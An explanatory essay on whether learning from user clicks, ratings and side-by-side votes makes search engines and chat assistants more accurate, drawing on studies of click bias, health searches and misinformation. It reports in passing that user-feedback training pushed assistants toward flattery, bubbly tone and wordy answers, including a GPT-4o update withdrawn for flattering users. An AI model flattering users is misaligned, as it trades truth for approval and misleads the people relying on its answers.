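# Ranked search results and single AI answers: does learning from users reward accuracy in both?

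## How search engines and chat assistants learn from their users

People now mostly look things up online with either a search engine or an assistant. A search engine, such as Google or Bing, takes a few words and returns a ranked list of existing web pages. An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, takes a message and replies with new text that a language model writes, sometimes after searching the web. The companies behind both tools record what people do next. A usage signal is anything users do that a system can record and learn from, such as a click, a rating, a follow-up message, or a return visit the next day.

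Search companies have used signals from users, such as clicks, for more than twenty years. In the early 2000s, commercial engines began to replace hand-built ranking formulas with machine-learned ones, and click logs supplied training examples far more cheaply than paid judges could. Some engineers credit clicks with much of the progress in search since then and expect assistants to progress in the same way. Such progress would not necessarily include greater accuracy, meaning that more of the answers are true.

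### The argument from search

Spelled out, the case for expecting accuracy runs like this:

1. Search engines learned from what their users clicked.
2. Users pass over bad results and click on good ones.
3. So learning from use made search results more accurate.
4. Assistants learn from their users too.
5. So assistants will become accurate in the same way.

Different people have asserted different parts of the argument. Researchers at Microsoft write that clicks have driven improvements in search engines since the early 2000s, and that Bing and Copilot are as good as they are because they keep learning from people's interactions. These claims cover premises 1 and 4. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) call clicks an important signal for training ranking models, possibly the most important one. They expect mouse movements to serve a similar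 purpose for language models and to start a "data flywheel", a loop in which a better product attracts more users, whose behaviour then improves the product.

Neither group extends its claims to accuracy. The Microsoft researchers write about improvement and satisfaction, while Chang and colleagues measured preference. They recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 paid workers reading answers from language models, and used the recordings to predict which of two answers a worker would prefer. The predictions were correct 55% of the time with the text alone and 64% with the recordings added. But the workers chose topics they had probably heard of but didn't know well, and were instructed to ask non-factual questions, so the experiment can't show whether people's behaviour depends on whether what they read is true.

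The best evidence that user reports can help make a chat assistant more accurate comes from OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). The company wrote that answers ChatGPT users had flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for improving the factual accuracy of GPT-4, its new model at the time, and that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to produce factual content. It is hard to say how much the flags helped, because the 40% compares two different models and OpenAI did not separate the effect of the flags from that of other changes.

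A Google witness testified at the company's antitrust trial that it uses clicks in ranking, according to Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits*. If users pass over results that are off the topic, learning from their clicks will make results more relevant. It will make results more accurate only if users also pass over false ones. Google says in *Automatically generating and ranking results*, a public explanation of its search engine, that it uses interaction data to assess whether results are relevant to queries. For trustworthiness, it cites other evidence, such as links from prominent websites and feedback from its quality evaluation process. So even if Google's results did grow more accurate over the years, clicks may account for only a small part of the improvement.

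Prospect's *Chatbots may not get better. Look at how search engines got worse* (2025) disputes that search improved. It argues that marketers learned to manipulate rankings faster than engineers could repair them, and that chatbots that learn from their users face a further problem because people like flattery. The point about flattery bears directly on premise 5, but the complaint about marketers leaves open whether clicks favoured true pages over false ones.

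### One question in two systems

Suppose someone wants to know why the ocean is salty.

When a person types a question into a search engine, the engine first retrieves candidate pages from its index by matching words and meanings. A ranking model then scores each candidate, using features such as the match between query and text, links from other sites and the past behaviour of users. The engine shows the top ten or so as links with short extracts. Suppose the person skims the extracts, skips the first link, clicks the second, reads for a minute and does not come back. The engine logs this behaviour, and in a later round of training the skip and the click serve as slight evidence that the second page should score higher for this query. One person's click changes almost nothing, but thousands of people ask about salt in the ocean and see many of the same pages, so the clicks on each page add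 up.

In an assistant, the person types the same question as a prompt, and the system may or may not retrieve web pages before answering. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) sent 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and to five systems that compose answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a search tool it could choose to use, consulted less than one web page per query on average, while Perplexity's Sonar consulted 14. The model then writes one answer, using whatever the system has found. The person may rate the answer, write back or leave. Leaving is hard to interpret because the person may have got what they wanted or given up.

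An assistant's answer is also less stable than a web page. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither" five minutes later, the response changed in up to 27% of cases. Search results change too, and after two months only 45% of the pages in Google's ordinary results were the same. But a page that stays in the list shows every visitor the same text unless its owner edits it, so a thousand visits give a thousand observations of the same thing. If a thousand people ask an assistant about the ocean, they may read many different answers, and the maker has to work out what the well-liked ones had in common.

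Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, give a detailed account of the last step, later training, at Meta. They first chose a signal to train on, the heart emoji that users of the company's assistant can attach to a reply. Their criteria were that the signal be plentiful, unambiguous, and correlated with people continuing to use the product, and did not include truth. They then assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, and labeled them 1 if the reply got a heart and 0 if it did not. They used these to train a separate model to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. Finally, they had the assistant's own model produce four candidate replies at a time and trained it on the highest-scoring one, using separate scores for helpfulness and safety to balance the heart score.

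In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% when the heart score had a small weight and by 28% when it had a larger one. The most visible change in the replies was a more positive and bubbly tone. Han and colleagues recommend using the heart score only together with separate checks, including one for factuality. These checks are needed because an explanation of ocean salt that receives no heart gets a 0 whether it is correct or wrong.

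Premise 4 therefore holds for at least some assistants, though how much they learn from users varies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes training directly on a usage signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chat model in production, reports that models predicting whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation were unsuitable for direct training. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and seldom gave one to an early clarifying question, so a model trained on this feedback came to favour wordy answers over asking what the person meant. The developers used the predicted scores only as an extra input when choosing among candidate replies.

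### Relevance, satisfaction and correctness

Three properties are easily confused here, and three imagined pages about why the ocean is salty can help distinguish them. Most of the salt comes from rocks on land. Rain slowly dissolves it, and rivers carry it to the sea. Vents in the sea floor add more.

A geology department has published a correct explanation of why the sea is salty, but it is full of chemistry and most visitors give up halfway. A hobbyist has written a short, friendly page with good pictures, claiming that the salt comes mainly from decayed fish and shells. The claim is false, but visitors leave satisfied. A cookery site has an accurate guide to buying sea salt.

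Relevance is how well a document or answer fits what the user asked for, whether or not it is true. The geology page and the hobbyist's page are both relevant, but the cookery guide isn't. Satisfaction is the user's own sense of having got what they came for, and the hobbyist's page satisfies users most. Only the geology page and the cookery guide are correct. An engine that learns from clicks will soon push the cookery guide down the list, because people can see at a glance that it is about the wrong thing. Clicks may well favour the hobbyist's page over the geology page.

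This can happen even when visitors are sensible. They ask because they don't know the answer, so they are badly placed to judge the one they get. Chang and colleagues note that answers from widely used models usually contain no errors obvious to a reader new to the topic, which made their workers' preferences hard to predict.

### Explicit signals, implicit signals and the satisfied click

Usage signals are either explicit or implicit. Users give explicit signals on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a report that an answer is wrong. Implicit signals are by-products of use, such as clicks, scrolling, time on a page or return visits the next day.

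Explicit signals are easier to interpret but scarce. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and at Meta about 0.1% of the assistant's messages received a heart. The hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, where there is often no fact to get right. Implicit signals are plentiful, but someone has to decide what they mean. For example, one rule in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) labelled a chatbot's message as good if the human's next message expressed joy and was at least five words long. The paper describes such signals as coarse proxies for quality.

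The standard way to refine click data in search is to count only satisfied clicks, meaning clicks followed by 30 seconds or more on the page, or the last click of a session. This assumes that people leave useless pages quickly. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) tested the 30-second rule on 7,500 queries sampled from the logs of a commercial search engine. Human judges estimated how satisfied the user had been with each click, and counted 82.8% of the clicks as satisfied. The rule was wrong in both directions. One user spent 55 seconds on a difficult page about abdominal aortic aneurysm, but the judges marked the click as dissatisfied. Another spent 19 seconds finding out what to serve with chicken parmesan, and the judges marked that click as satisfied.

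In the ocean example, the rule could count a click on the geology page as satisfied even if the user struggled for a minute and gave up. Kim and colleagues showed that allowing for a page's topic, length and reading difficulty gives better estimates of satisfaction. The judges rated how satisfied the user was likely to be, but did not separately rate whether the page was true.

### Correctness sensitivity

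What the argument from search needs is a signal that correct answers get more often than wrong ones. The size of that gap is the signal's correctness sensitivity, or d:

d = P(favourable signal | correct) − P(favourable signal | wrong)

The quantity d is the share of correct answers that get a favourable signal minus the share of wrong answers that get one. If d is 1, every correct answer gets a favourable signal and no wrong answer does. If d is 0, the signal carries no information about whether an answer is correct. If users favour wrong answers over correct ones, d is negative, and training on the signal makes the system less accurate.

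Suppose that 70 out of 100 answers are correct, and that users approve 90% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so d is 0.10.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 63 | 24 | 87 |
| Not approved | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of the 87 approved answers, 63 (72%) are correct. The maker already knew that 70% of all the answers were correct, so the approvals add very little information. The unapproved answers at the bottom of the table are a worse guide, because treating them all as mistakes would penalise seven correct answers and six wrong ones. If users approved only 30% of the wrong answers, d would be 0.60 and nearly 88% of the approved answers would be correct.

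A small d can still be useful. If a thousand people visit each of two pages, and 90% approve of the correct one and 80% of the wrong one, the gap is far too large to be chance, and a ranking model can learn from it. But other things also affect approval. If a warm tone adds 15 points whatever the content, a warm wrong answer gets 95% approval and a plain correct one gets 90%. More data would then make the maker more confident that the wrong answer is better.

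A rare signal can have a low d even when it is very informative. If 0.1% of answers get a heart and all of those answers are correct, d is only a little more than 0.001, although a heart would then be perfect proof of correctness. For hearts, thumbs and flags, it makes more sense to calculate d only over the answers that users rated, whether positively or negatively. OpenAI's flags could have a high d, since users are reporting errors outright, but that depends on how many wrong answers users notice and how many correct ones they flag by mistake, and OpenAI gave neither figure.

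Five differences between ranking pages and composing an answer could change d, and they need not all push the same way:

- **Alternatives.** A results page offers several links at once, so a click is partly a comparison. An assistant usually gives one answer, and its feedback is coarser, as Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NExT-Search*, point out.
- **Named sources.** Search results show where each page comes from, and a reader may know which sites to avoid. An assistant may merge several sources or name none.
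- **Checkable questions.** A signal can follow the truth only where users have some way of finding it out, and people bring different questions to the two tools. Microsoft found that tasks in Copilot were generally more complex than those in Bing searches.
- **The power to write whatever pleases.** A search engine has to choose among pages that exist. An assistant can produce the friendly page about the fish on demand.
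- **Follow-up messages.** People write back to an assistant, and someone who reports that the suggested code crashed has supplied information about correctness that a click rarely contains.

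## How often search clicks led people to true answers

Premise 3 of the argument from search is that learning from use made search results more accurate. Testing it requires questions with known answers and a record of what people clicked when they searched for those answers. Ryen White, a researcher at Microsoft, used both to study medical questions in *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013). The pages people settled on were correct slightly more often than the pages Bing ranked first, but only about half the time.

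### Clicks on 674 medical questions

White collected yes-or-no medical questions from Bing's logs and kept 674 on which two physicians agreed. The true answer was "yes" for 55% and "no" for the rest. Human judges labelled each caption on the results page (the title and short extract) and each linked page by the answer it gave. The table shows how often the top result was correct, and how often people's satisfied clicks led to a correct page.

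| | All questions | Questions where the truth was "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Top result | 45.0% | 22.9% |
| First satisfied click | 50.0% | 27.9% |
| Last satisfied click | 52.3% | 29.4% |

People's choices were 5 to 7 points more accurate than the ranking. This supports premise 3, since an engine that moved the chosen pages up would have become a little more accurate. The improvement also appears where the truth was "no", so a preference for "yes" can't explain all of it. But answering "yes" to every question without searching would have been right 55% of the time, more often than the last satisfied click was.

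The 5 to 7 point gain differs from correctness sensitivity, d, which is calculated from the share of displayed correct results that got a click and the share of displayed wrong results that did. Some of the gain may also have little to do with truth. If the top page doesn't answer the question, people will move to one that does, and some of those answers will be right.

### A preference for "yes"

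Of the clicks on captions that gave a "yes" or a "no", 71.6% went to a "yes". Bing returned more "yes" results than "no" results, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people preferred "yes". Skips, where someone passes over a higher result to click a lower one, are better evidence. In 42% of skips people passed over a "no" to click a "yes", and in only 9% did they do the reverse. A surplus of "yes" results can't easily explain that gap, because both kinds of skip need one "yes" and one "no" on the page. The two kinds would be about equally common if people ignored the answers and the order of the results was unrelated to them.

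A ranking model trained on these clicks would learn the preference along with whatever good judgement the clicks contain. Suppose one page correctly says that antibiotics don't help with colds, another recommends them, and people who see both choose the second by three to two. For this question d is negative, but for a treatment that works, the same preference would make the model more accurate. The net effect depends on how often the true answer is "yes".

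White and Horvitz, in *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, warn that ranking algorithms may come to favour myths and misconceptions if many people click on results that support them. This is a prediction, and they did not compare a ranking before and after it learned from such clicks.

The 2013 figures also come from one search engine, one kind of question and a log that is now more than a decade old. White left out questions on which the physicians disagreed, where people might have found the truth even harder to recognise. On the other hand, true answers are probably hard to pick out on medical questions, because few people can check an answer on the spot and many are hoping for a particular one. Clicks on everyday facts may follow the truth much more closely.

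### How far results sway the people who click

Clicks can correct a ranking only if people judge the results for themselves. In a later study, *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* (2014), White asked people what they believed about medical questions, such as whether congestive heart failure is a heart attack, before and after they searched. Searching changed their beliefs only slightly, and the changes tended towards "yes". Their prior beliefs affected how they searched, and contrary results did little to shift strong beliefs. Someone who starts out wrong is therefore likely to click on results that favour the wrong answer.

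People with less settled views may follow the results instead. In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) asked 60 students whether each of ten medical treatments helped, did not help, or had inconclusive evidence behind it. The students judged two treatments without search results, and 43% of those decisions were correct. For each of the other eight, they saw a page of ten results, of which either eight or two were correct and the rest were wrong. Accuracy rose to 65% when most of the results were correct and fell to 23% when most were wrong.

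The mostly wrong pages always had a correct result among the first three, but the students rarely trusted it over the rest. On these pages, students who said they knew the treatment well made correct decisions 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Even 34% was lower than the students' accuracy with no search results. So a bad ranking can persuade people of a wrong answer, and a search engine may then count their clicks as evidence that the ranking is good.

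The students clicked more results when they decided correctly (3.7 on average) than when they decided the opposite of the truth (3.0). This was the one hint of accuracy in their behaviour, but a search engine would struggle to use it, because people also click many results when they can't find what they want.

Real search results can be just as lopsided. Pogacar and colleagues cite White and Hassan's finding that, on a major search engine, about 81% of the top ten results for treatment questions said the treatment helped and 7% said it did not. Clinical evidence is much less encouraging. White and Horvitz describe 268 medical reviews that matched questions people had asked Bing. The reviews came from Cochrane, an organisation that pools evidence from medical trials, and only 45.5% of them concluded that the treatment helped or might help.

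Clicks may not be the only cause of this skew. In *Content Bias in Online Health Search* (2014), White and Hassan also found it in the engine's index (the pages available to rank), and traced part of it to particular ranking signals and to words in people's queries. If most pages published about a treatment are favourable, an engine that had never recorded a click would still show mostly favourable pages.

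### Searching to check the news

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged whether popular news articles were true, with or without encouragement to search online first. Professional fact-checkers supplied the correct verdicts. In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles, even though people who search to check a claim are presumably trying to be careful.

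In one study, people judged whether an article was true, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false.

Searching often raised belief in true articles too, so the last column below subtracts the change in belief for false articles from the change for true ones. A positive number means that searching helped people tell true articles from false ones.

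| Experiment | Belief in true articles | Belief in false articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +7.2 points | +5.7 points | +1.5 |
| 2. Same people, before and after | +2.1 | +7.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. As 2, months after publication | +4.7 | +6.6 | −1.9 |
| 4. As 2, COVID-19 articles | +3.0 | +6.7 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, Google required | +15.0 | +10.7 | +4.3 |

The differences are small and inconsistent in direction. Searching seems to have made people more likely to believe what they had read, but not reliably better at telling true from false.

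The results they saw may explain why. In the fifth experiment, 38% of people searching about a false article saw at least one unreliable news site, against 15% of those searching about a true one. The wording of the search also mattered. For a false article warning of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that included both words returned at least one unreliable site, while searches that included "famine" without "engineered" returned none. Aslett and colleagues analysed the results that Google displayed, not the ones people clicked, so the experiment shows more about what searchers have to choose from than about how they choose.

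Searching can help people recognise misleading content. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after an internet search, with the average score for content falling from 2.2 to 1.9. These viewers were already sceptical, which may have led them to look for rebuttals.

### Newer tests of search engines

Search engines have changed a lot since White's log. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Online Health Search*, Hashavit, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked 117 paid participants to find out whether particular treatments worked, using any search engine they liked. Correct answers earned a bonus. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", and 47% of their answers were correct. They got 61% right for treatments that work but only 35% for treatments that don't, about what guessing among three options would achieve.

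Nearly a third of the answers came from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and these were the least accurate of those from the most-used sites, so poor websites were not the main problem. PubMed's answers were less accurate partly because papers on a treatment tend to favour it. Hashavit and colleagues had people read the abstracts of 1,778 PubMed papers, and 68% of the papers supported the treatment.

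Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024), in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, measured the accuracy of the search results themselves, using 150 health questions on Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. Between 50% and 70% of the results gave the correct answer. Most of the others gave no clear answer. Of all the results that did give one, 80–90% were correct. This is far better than White's 45%. Search may well have improved, but the studies also used different questions, and this one used software to extract answers from the pages, while White used human judges.

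Accuracy hardly changed between the first result and the twentieth. The engines evidently found mostly correct pages, but the order within the top twenty did little to put the correct ones first. A simulated user who took the majority view of three answers made no fewer mistakes than one who stopped at the first answer.

Researchers studying news searches can compare what people choose with what the engine shows them, but they usually rate the reliability of whole sites, not the truth of single pages. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), Robertson, Green and colleagues recorded Google searches by several hundred Americans around two elections. In 2020, 0.72% of the average participant's results pages contained an unreliable news site, but 2.03% of the results that participants followed led to one. The first figure is a share of pages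 and the second a share of results, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, people appear to have chosen less reliable sources than Google offered them, so copying their choices would probably have made the ranking less reliable.

Much of the gap may come from people looking for a site they already like. In *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) examined about 14 billion Bing results pages and found that 82% of visits to unreliable sites came from navigational queries, in which people search for a particular site. In other searches, people ended up on an unreliable site only three or four times in a thousand. When someone types a site's name and clicks on it, the click is evidence that the engine found the right site, but not that the site is accurate. Accuracy could suffer if the engine let those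 clicks raise the site's ranking for informational queries, where people want facts or explanations.

### Other reasons results may be accurate

To find out how much clicks contributed to any gain in accuracy, a search company would have to train the same engine with and without click data and score both versions against known answers. Logs like White's can't isolate the effect of clicks because the engine they record used many signals at once.

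Links between websites are one of the oldest such signals. PageRank, the formula on which Google built its early reputation, scores a page higher when more pages link to it and gives more weight to links from high-scoring pages. These links are made by people who run websites, some of whom, such as librarians and doctors, know the subject. Pew Research Center (2010) described how a low-budget health information site for North Carolina ranked near the top of Google for several health searches, helped by its many links and careful labelling. Links can mislead, since publishers of false stories can link to one another, but they don't depend on whether a searcher can recognise the truth.

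Google also pays people to rate the quality of its results against written guidelines, which set stricter standards for subjects such as health and money. Raters can look up who runs a site and what experts say, which most searchers won't do. In its public explanation of search, Google cites links and these ratings as its evidence of trustworthiness. Bing in 2010 and Google in 2012 also began to show boxes of information about common symptoms, drawn from sources they considered trustworthy.

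Hashavit and colleagues built a small system that gives an idea of how much such signals can add. For each of 170 treatment questions, they gathered about 10 relevant papers from PubMed and recorded whether each one supported the treatment. Siding with the majority of papers gave the correct answer to 58% of the questions. They then trained a model on physicians' verdicts, using each paper's age, citation count and journal influence. The best version answered 72% of the questions correctly, and its score on treatments that don't work rose from 13 out of 30 to 20. The improvement may have come from authority signals such as citations, which do for papers roughly what links do for web pages. But the model may simply have learned from the physicians' verdicts that medical papers are too optimistic. Clicks from people who prefer "yes" would not have taught it that.

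## Alternatives on the results page and what replaces them

In White's study of medical questions, the pages people chose were correct slightly more often than Bing's top results. People could pass over a wrong page for a better one only because Bing showed several results. An assistant that gives a single answer offers no such choice, so its maker has to get comparisons some other way.

### What people look at before they click

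In the early 2000s it was unclear whether people chose among search results or just clicked whatever came first. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues investigated this by tracking the eyes of 34 Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions. Half the questions asked for a particular web page, such as the home page of a statistician named Michael Jordan, and half asked for a fact, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The eye tracker produced usable recordings for 29 of the students.

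The students mostly read from the top down. Before clicking the third link, they had looked at the second in 83% of cases and at the first in 74%. They looked only about half the time at the link just below the one they clicked. They looked at the top two extracts about equally often but clicked the first far more.

Google's first result may usually have been better than its second, or the students may have trusted Google to put the better one first. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave the same questions to 22 more students and secretly changed some of their results. One group saw Google's normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse. None of the students suspected anything. Separate judges saw the extracts in random order and ranked them by how likely each seemed to lead to relevant information.

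Both explanations were partly right. In the normal order, when students clicked only one of the top two links, they chose the first link 19 times out of 20 if the judges preferred it. If the judges preferred the second link, students chose it 2 times out of 7. With the top two swapped, they chose the second link 7 times out of 17 when the judges preferred it. These numbers are small, but the difference between 19 out of 20 and 2 out of 7 is too large to attribute to chance. People click a highly ranked link partly because the engine ranked it highly, which Joachims and colleagues call trust bias. Trust bias is one part of position bias, the extra clicks a result gets because of its rank. The other part is that people see the top results more often.

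The reversed pages revealed a second problem, quality bias: people clicked on worse results when the better ones were far down the page. Judges had ranked the extracts, with 1 as the best. For clicks on the top five links, the average rank was 2.67 among students who saw the normal or swapped order and 3.27 among those who saw the reversed order.

Clicks are therefore a poor absolute measure of a page's quality. If 30% of searchers click a page, it may be good, or it may be mediocre but listed first or alongside even worse results.

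### Turning clicks into comparisons

Joachims and colleagues got more out of the same clicks by treating them as choices between links. Suppose a results page has seven links and someone clicks links 1, 3 and 5. Since people read from the top down, this person probably saw link 2 before clicking link 3, and saw links 2 and 4 before clicking link 5. The clicks therefore yield three preferences:

- link 3 over link 2
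- link 5 over link 2
- link 5 over link 4

The click on link 1 provides no evidence that it is better than another link, because the person skipped no links to reach it. The clicks also provide no evidence against links 6 and 7, which the person may never have looked at.

The researchers named this rule "Click > Skip Above". In the first group of students, its preferences matched the judges' 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for agreement between two judges. The rule was about as accurate when the researchers changed the order of the results, matching the judges 80% of the time on swapped pages and 83% on reversed ones. Trust bias affects this rule less because the rule counts only cases where someone didn't follow the engine's order. Quality bias affects it less because the clicked link and the skipped link come from the same page.

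The judges rated relevance, though, not whether what they read was true. For questions like the location of a mountain, a page that looks relevant will usually be right as well, so this study can't show what happens when a relevant-looking page is wrong. In the ocean example, someone might skip the geology department's dense page and click the hobbyist's friendly one about decayed fish. "Click > Skip Above" would then record a preference for the false page, and judges who saw only the extracts might well agree. The students may also have been better than most people at choosing results. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), a longer account of the study, describes them as more savvy than average users.

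Another weakness of the rule is that it can produce evidence only against the current order. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) points out that a system that learns from such preferences tends to reverse its own ranking unless engineers add something to prevent it.

### Correcting for rank

An alternative is to keep all the clicks and correct for the advantage of a high rank. The simplest version uses the examination model, which splits a click into two steps:

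P(click) = P(seen at that rank) × P(chosen if seen)

Suppose people search for why the ocean is salty, and the results page lists the cookery site's guide to buying sea salt first and the geology page fifth.

| | Rank | Seen | Chosen if seen | Clicks per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery guide | 1 | 90% | 20% | 180 |
| Geology page | 5 | 30% | 50% | 150 |

The cookery guide gets more clicks, even though people who see both pages are much more likely to choose the geology page. Dividing each page's clicks by the share of searchers who saw it gives 200 for the cookery guide and 500 for the geology page, which puts them in the right order.

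To make this correction, an engine needs an estimate of how often people look at each rank, which clicks alone can't provide if each page always stays in the same place. If the cookery guide is always first and the geology page always fifth, the log is equally consistent with people liking the cookery guide and with people not looking down the page. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, prove for a widely used type of model that the engine has to show the same page, or very similar pages, at different ranks. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel did this in a small pilot experiment by randomly moving lower results to the top. They then used the corrected clicks to substantially improve a working search engine.

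Later researchers have made the model more realistic. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) includes trust bias, which means that people who look at a top result may click it against their own preference. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) adds an effect similar to quality bias, based on the quality of the whole list. This was partly because a method that worked on simulated clicks did less well on real ones from the Chinese search engine Baidu.

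All of these corrections give a better estimate of what people would choose if rank didn't matter. If 70% of people who saw the hobbyist's page chose it, a perfect correction for position bias would still put that page at the top, above the geology page, even though its answer is false.

### Mixing two rankings on one page

Search companies also use comparison to choose between whole ranking systems. The usual method, an A/B test, gives some users the old system and others the new one, then compares their clicks or purchases. Interleaving mixes the two rankings into a single list. In the simplest form, a coin toss decides which ranking goes first, and the two then take turns adding their next result. A ranking misses its turn if that result is already in the list. The user sees an ordinary page, and if they click or buy something, the ranking that supplied it or placed it higher gets the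 credit.

Interleaving is far more sensitive than an A/B test because the same person judges both systems on the same search. An A/B test has to average out differences between the people in its two groups and between their searches. In ten experiments on Amazon's shopping search, *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* (Bi, Castells and colleagues, 2022) found its version of interleaving to be 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests.

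Mixing the lists can introduce its own errors. Suppose one ranking lists products 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other is identical except that it inserts a new product in second place. Products 2, 3 and 4 are all higher in the first ranking, so it gets credit for three products and the other gets credit for one. Random clicks would then make the first ranking look three times as good. Without a correction for this, interleaving favored the wrong ranking in three of Amazon's ten experiments.

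*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) reports that interleaving, which mixes listings from two rankings on one results page, was about 50 times faster than A/B testing at Airbnb. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect in 82% of 29 comparisons. One new ranking, designed for a goal other than bookings, lost clearly in interleaving because the old ranking's listings looked more attractive beside its own. When separate groups saw the two rankings, bookings didn't change. Showing options side by side can therefore exaggerate a difference in surface appeal, which would put a plain but correct page at a disadvantage next to a glossy one that is wrong.

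### One answer and its substitutes

When an assistant gives one answer, there are no ranks and so no position bias, but readers also lose the chance to compare results. They can't skip the answer for the one below, and they may not learn that sources disagree, which a list with conflicting captions would show. Trust may matter as much as before, since a reader who would have clicked the top link out of trust can just as easily accept the only answer.

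The simplest substitute is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it has the same weakness as a raw click because it rates an answer without comparing it to another. A thumbs-up for an explanation of ocean salt and a thumbs-down for mortgage advice are hard to compare, because the users have different standards and the questions differ in difficulty. Meta's hearts had this problem too, because no user had seen two replies to the same message.

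Many assistants have a button that gives the person a second answer to the same question. Pressing it is a little like "Click > Skip Above", because the person has seen the first answer and passed over it. It is also one-sided in the same way, since it can count only against the first answer. People press the button for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as wanting something shorter, and someone who believes a false answer has little reason to press it.

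Companies can also run A/B tests on two versions of an assistant, as Meta did to measure the effect of training on hearts. With millions of users, these tests can detect small differences in ratings or return visits. But each user still sees only one version, so the results show which version is more popular overall, not which answers were better. A GPT-4o update looked good in such a test before OpenAI withdrew it in 2025 for flattering users.

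The closest substitute for a results page is the side-by-side choice, in which a user sees two answers to the same question and picks one. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public collection of these choices for assistants that search the web. On the project's website, people typed any question they liked, read answers from two anonymous models and could vote for the one they preferred. In seven weeks the site gathered 12,652 votes and 24,069 conversations with 13 models. Voters judged answers to their own questions, which is an advantage over hired judges, who have to guess what a question was for.

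To check that people weren't voting at random, the researchers had three experts judge 100 comparisons. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with users 68% of the time. That is lower than the 80.8% for "Click > Skip Above", but the tasks were very different. Only 19% of the questions in *Search Arena* asked for a fact, and two sensible people can prefer different answers to a request for a recommendation.

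Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the winning answer as the correct one. Their voters tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations, though the preference for length was less than half as strong for factual questions. A side-by-side choice removes differences between people and between questions, but not differences in style between the answers. Whether the choice is evidence of accuracy depends first on how often one answer is right and the other wrong.

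### Why two answers from one model are weak rivals

The geology department and the hobbyist wrote their pages separately, so one could make a mistake that the other avoided. Two answers from the same model come from the same training. If the model learned the story about decayed fish, both answers may well include it, and then the user has no correct answer to choose.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, and let r be the correlation between the errors of the two answers. If r is 0, a mistake in one answer says nothing about the other. If r is 1, the two are always right or wrong together. The chance that exactly one of them is wrong is:

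P(exactly one wrong) = 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)

If two answers are independent and each is wrong with probability p, the chance that exactly one is wrong is 2p(1 − p), since either the first or the second could be the wrong one. A correlation of r between their errors multiplies this chance by (1 − r). If 30% of answers are wrong, exactly one is wrong in 42% of pairs when r is 0, but in only 8.4% when r is 0.8.

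This also limits correctness sensitivity. Let q be the chance that a user picks the correct answer when exactly one is correct, and suppose that in all other pairs the choice is a toss-up as far as truth is concerned. A correct answer meets a wrong rival with probability p(1 − r), so users pick it with probability 0.5 + p(1 − r)(q − 0.5). A wrong answer meets a correct rival with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), so users pick it with probability 0.5 − (1 − p)(1 − r)(q − 0.5). Subtracting gives:

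d = (1 − r)(q − 0.5)

The result does not depend on the error rate p. The table uses p = 0.3 and q = 0.65, on the assumption that users are moderately good at spotting the correct answer.

| Error correlation r | Both correct | Exactly one wrong | Both wrong | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 42.0% | 9.0% | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 57.4% | 25.2% | 17.4% | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 25.8% | 0.03 |

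At r = 0.8, users can reward accuracy in only 84 of every 1,000 choices. In the other 916, they can reward only other qualities, such as length, warmth or layout. A company with enough users can still detect a d of 0.03, but its model will learn mostly style from these choices.

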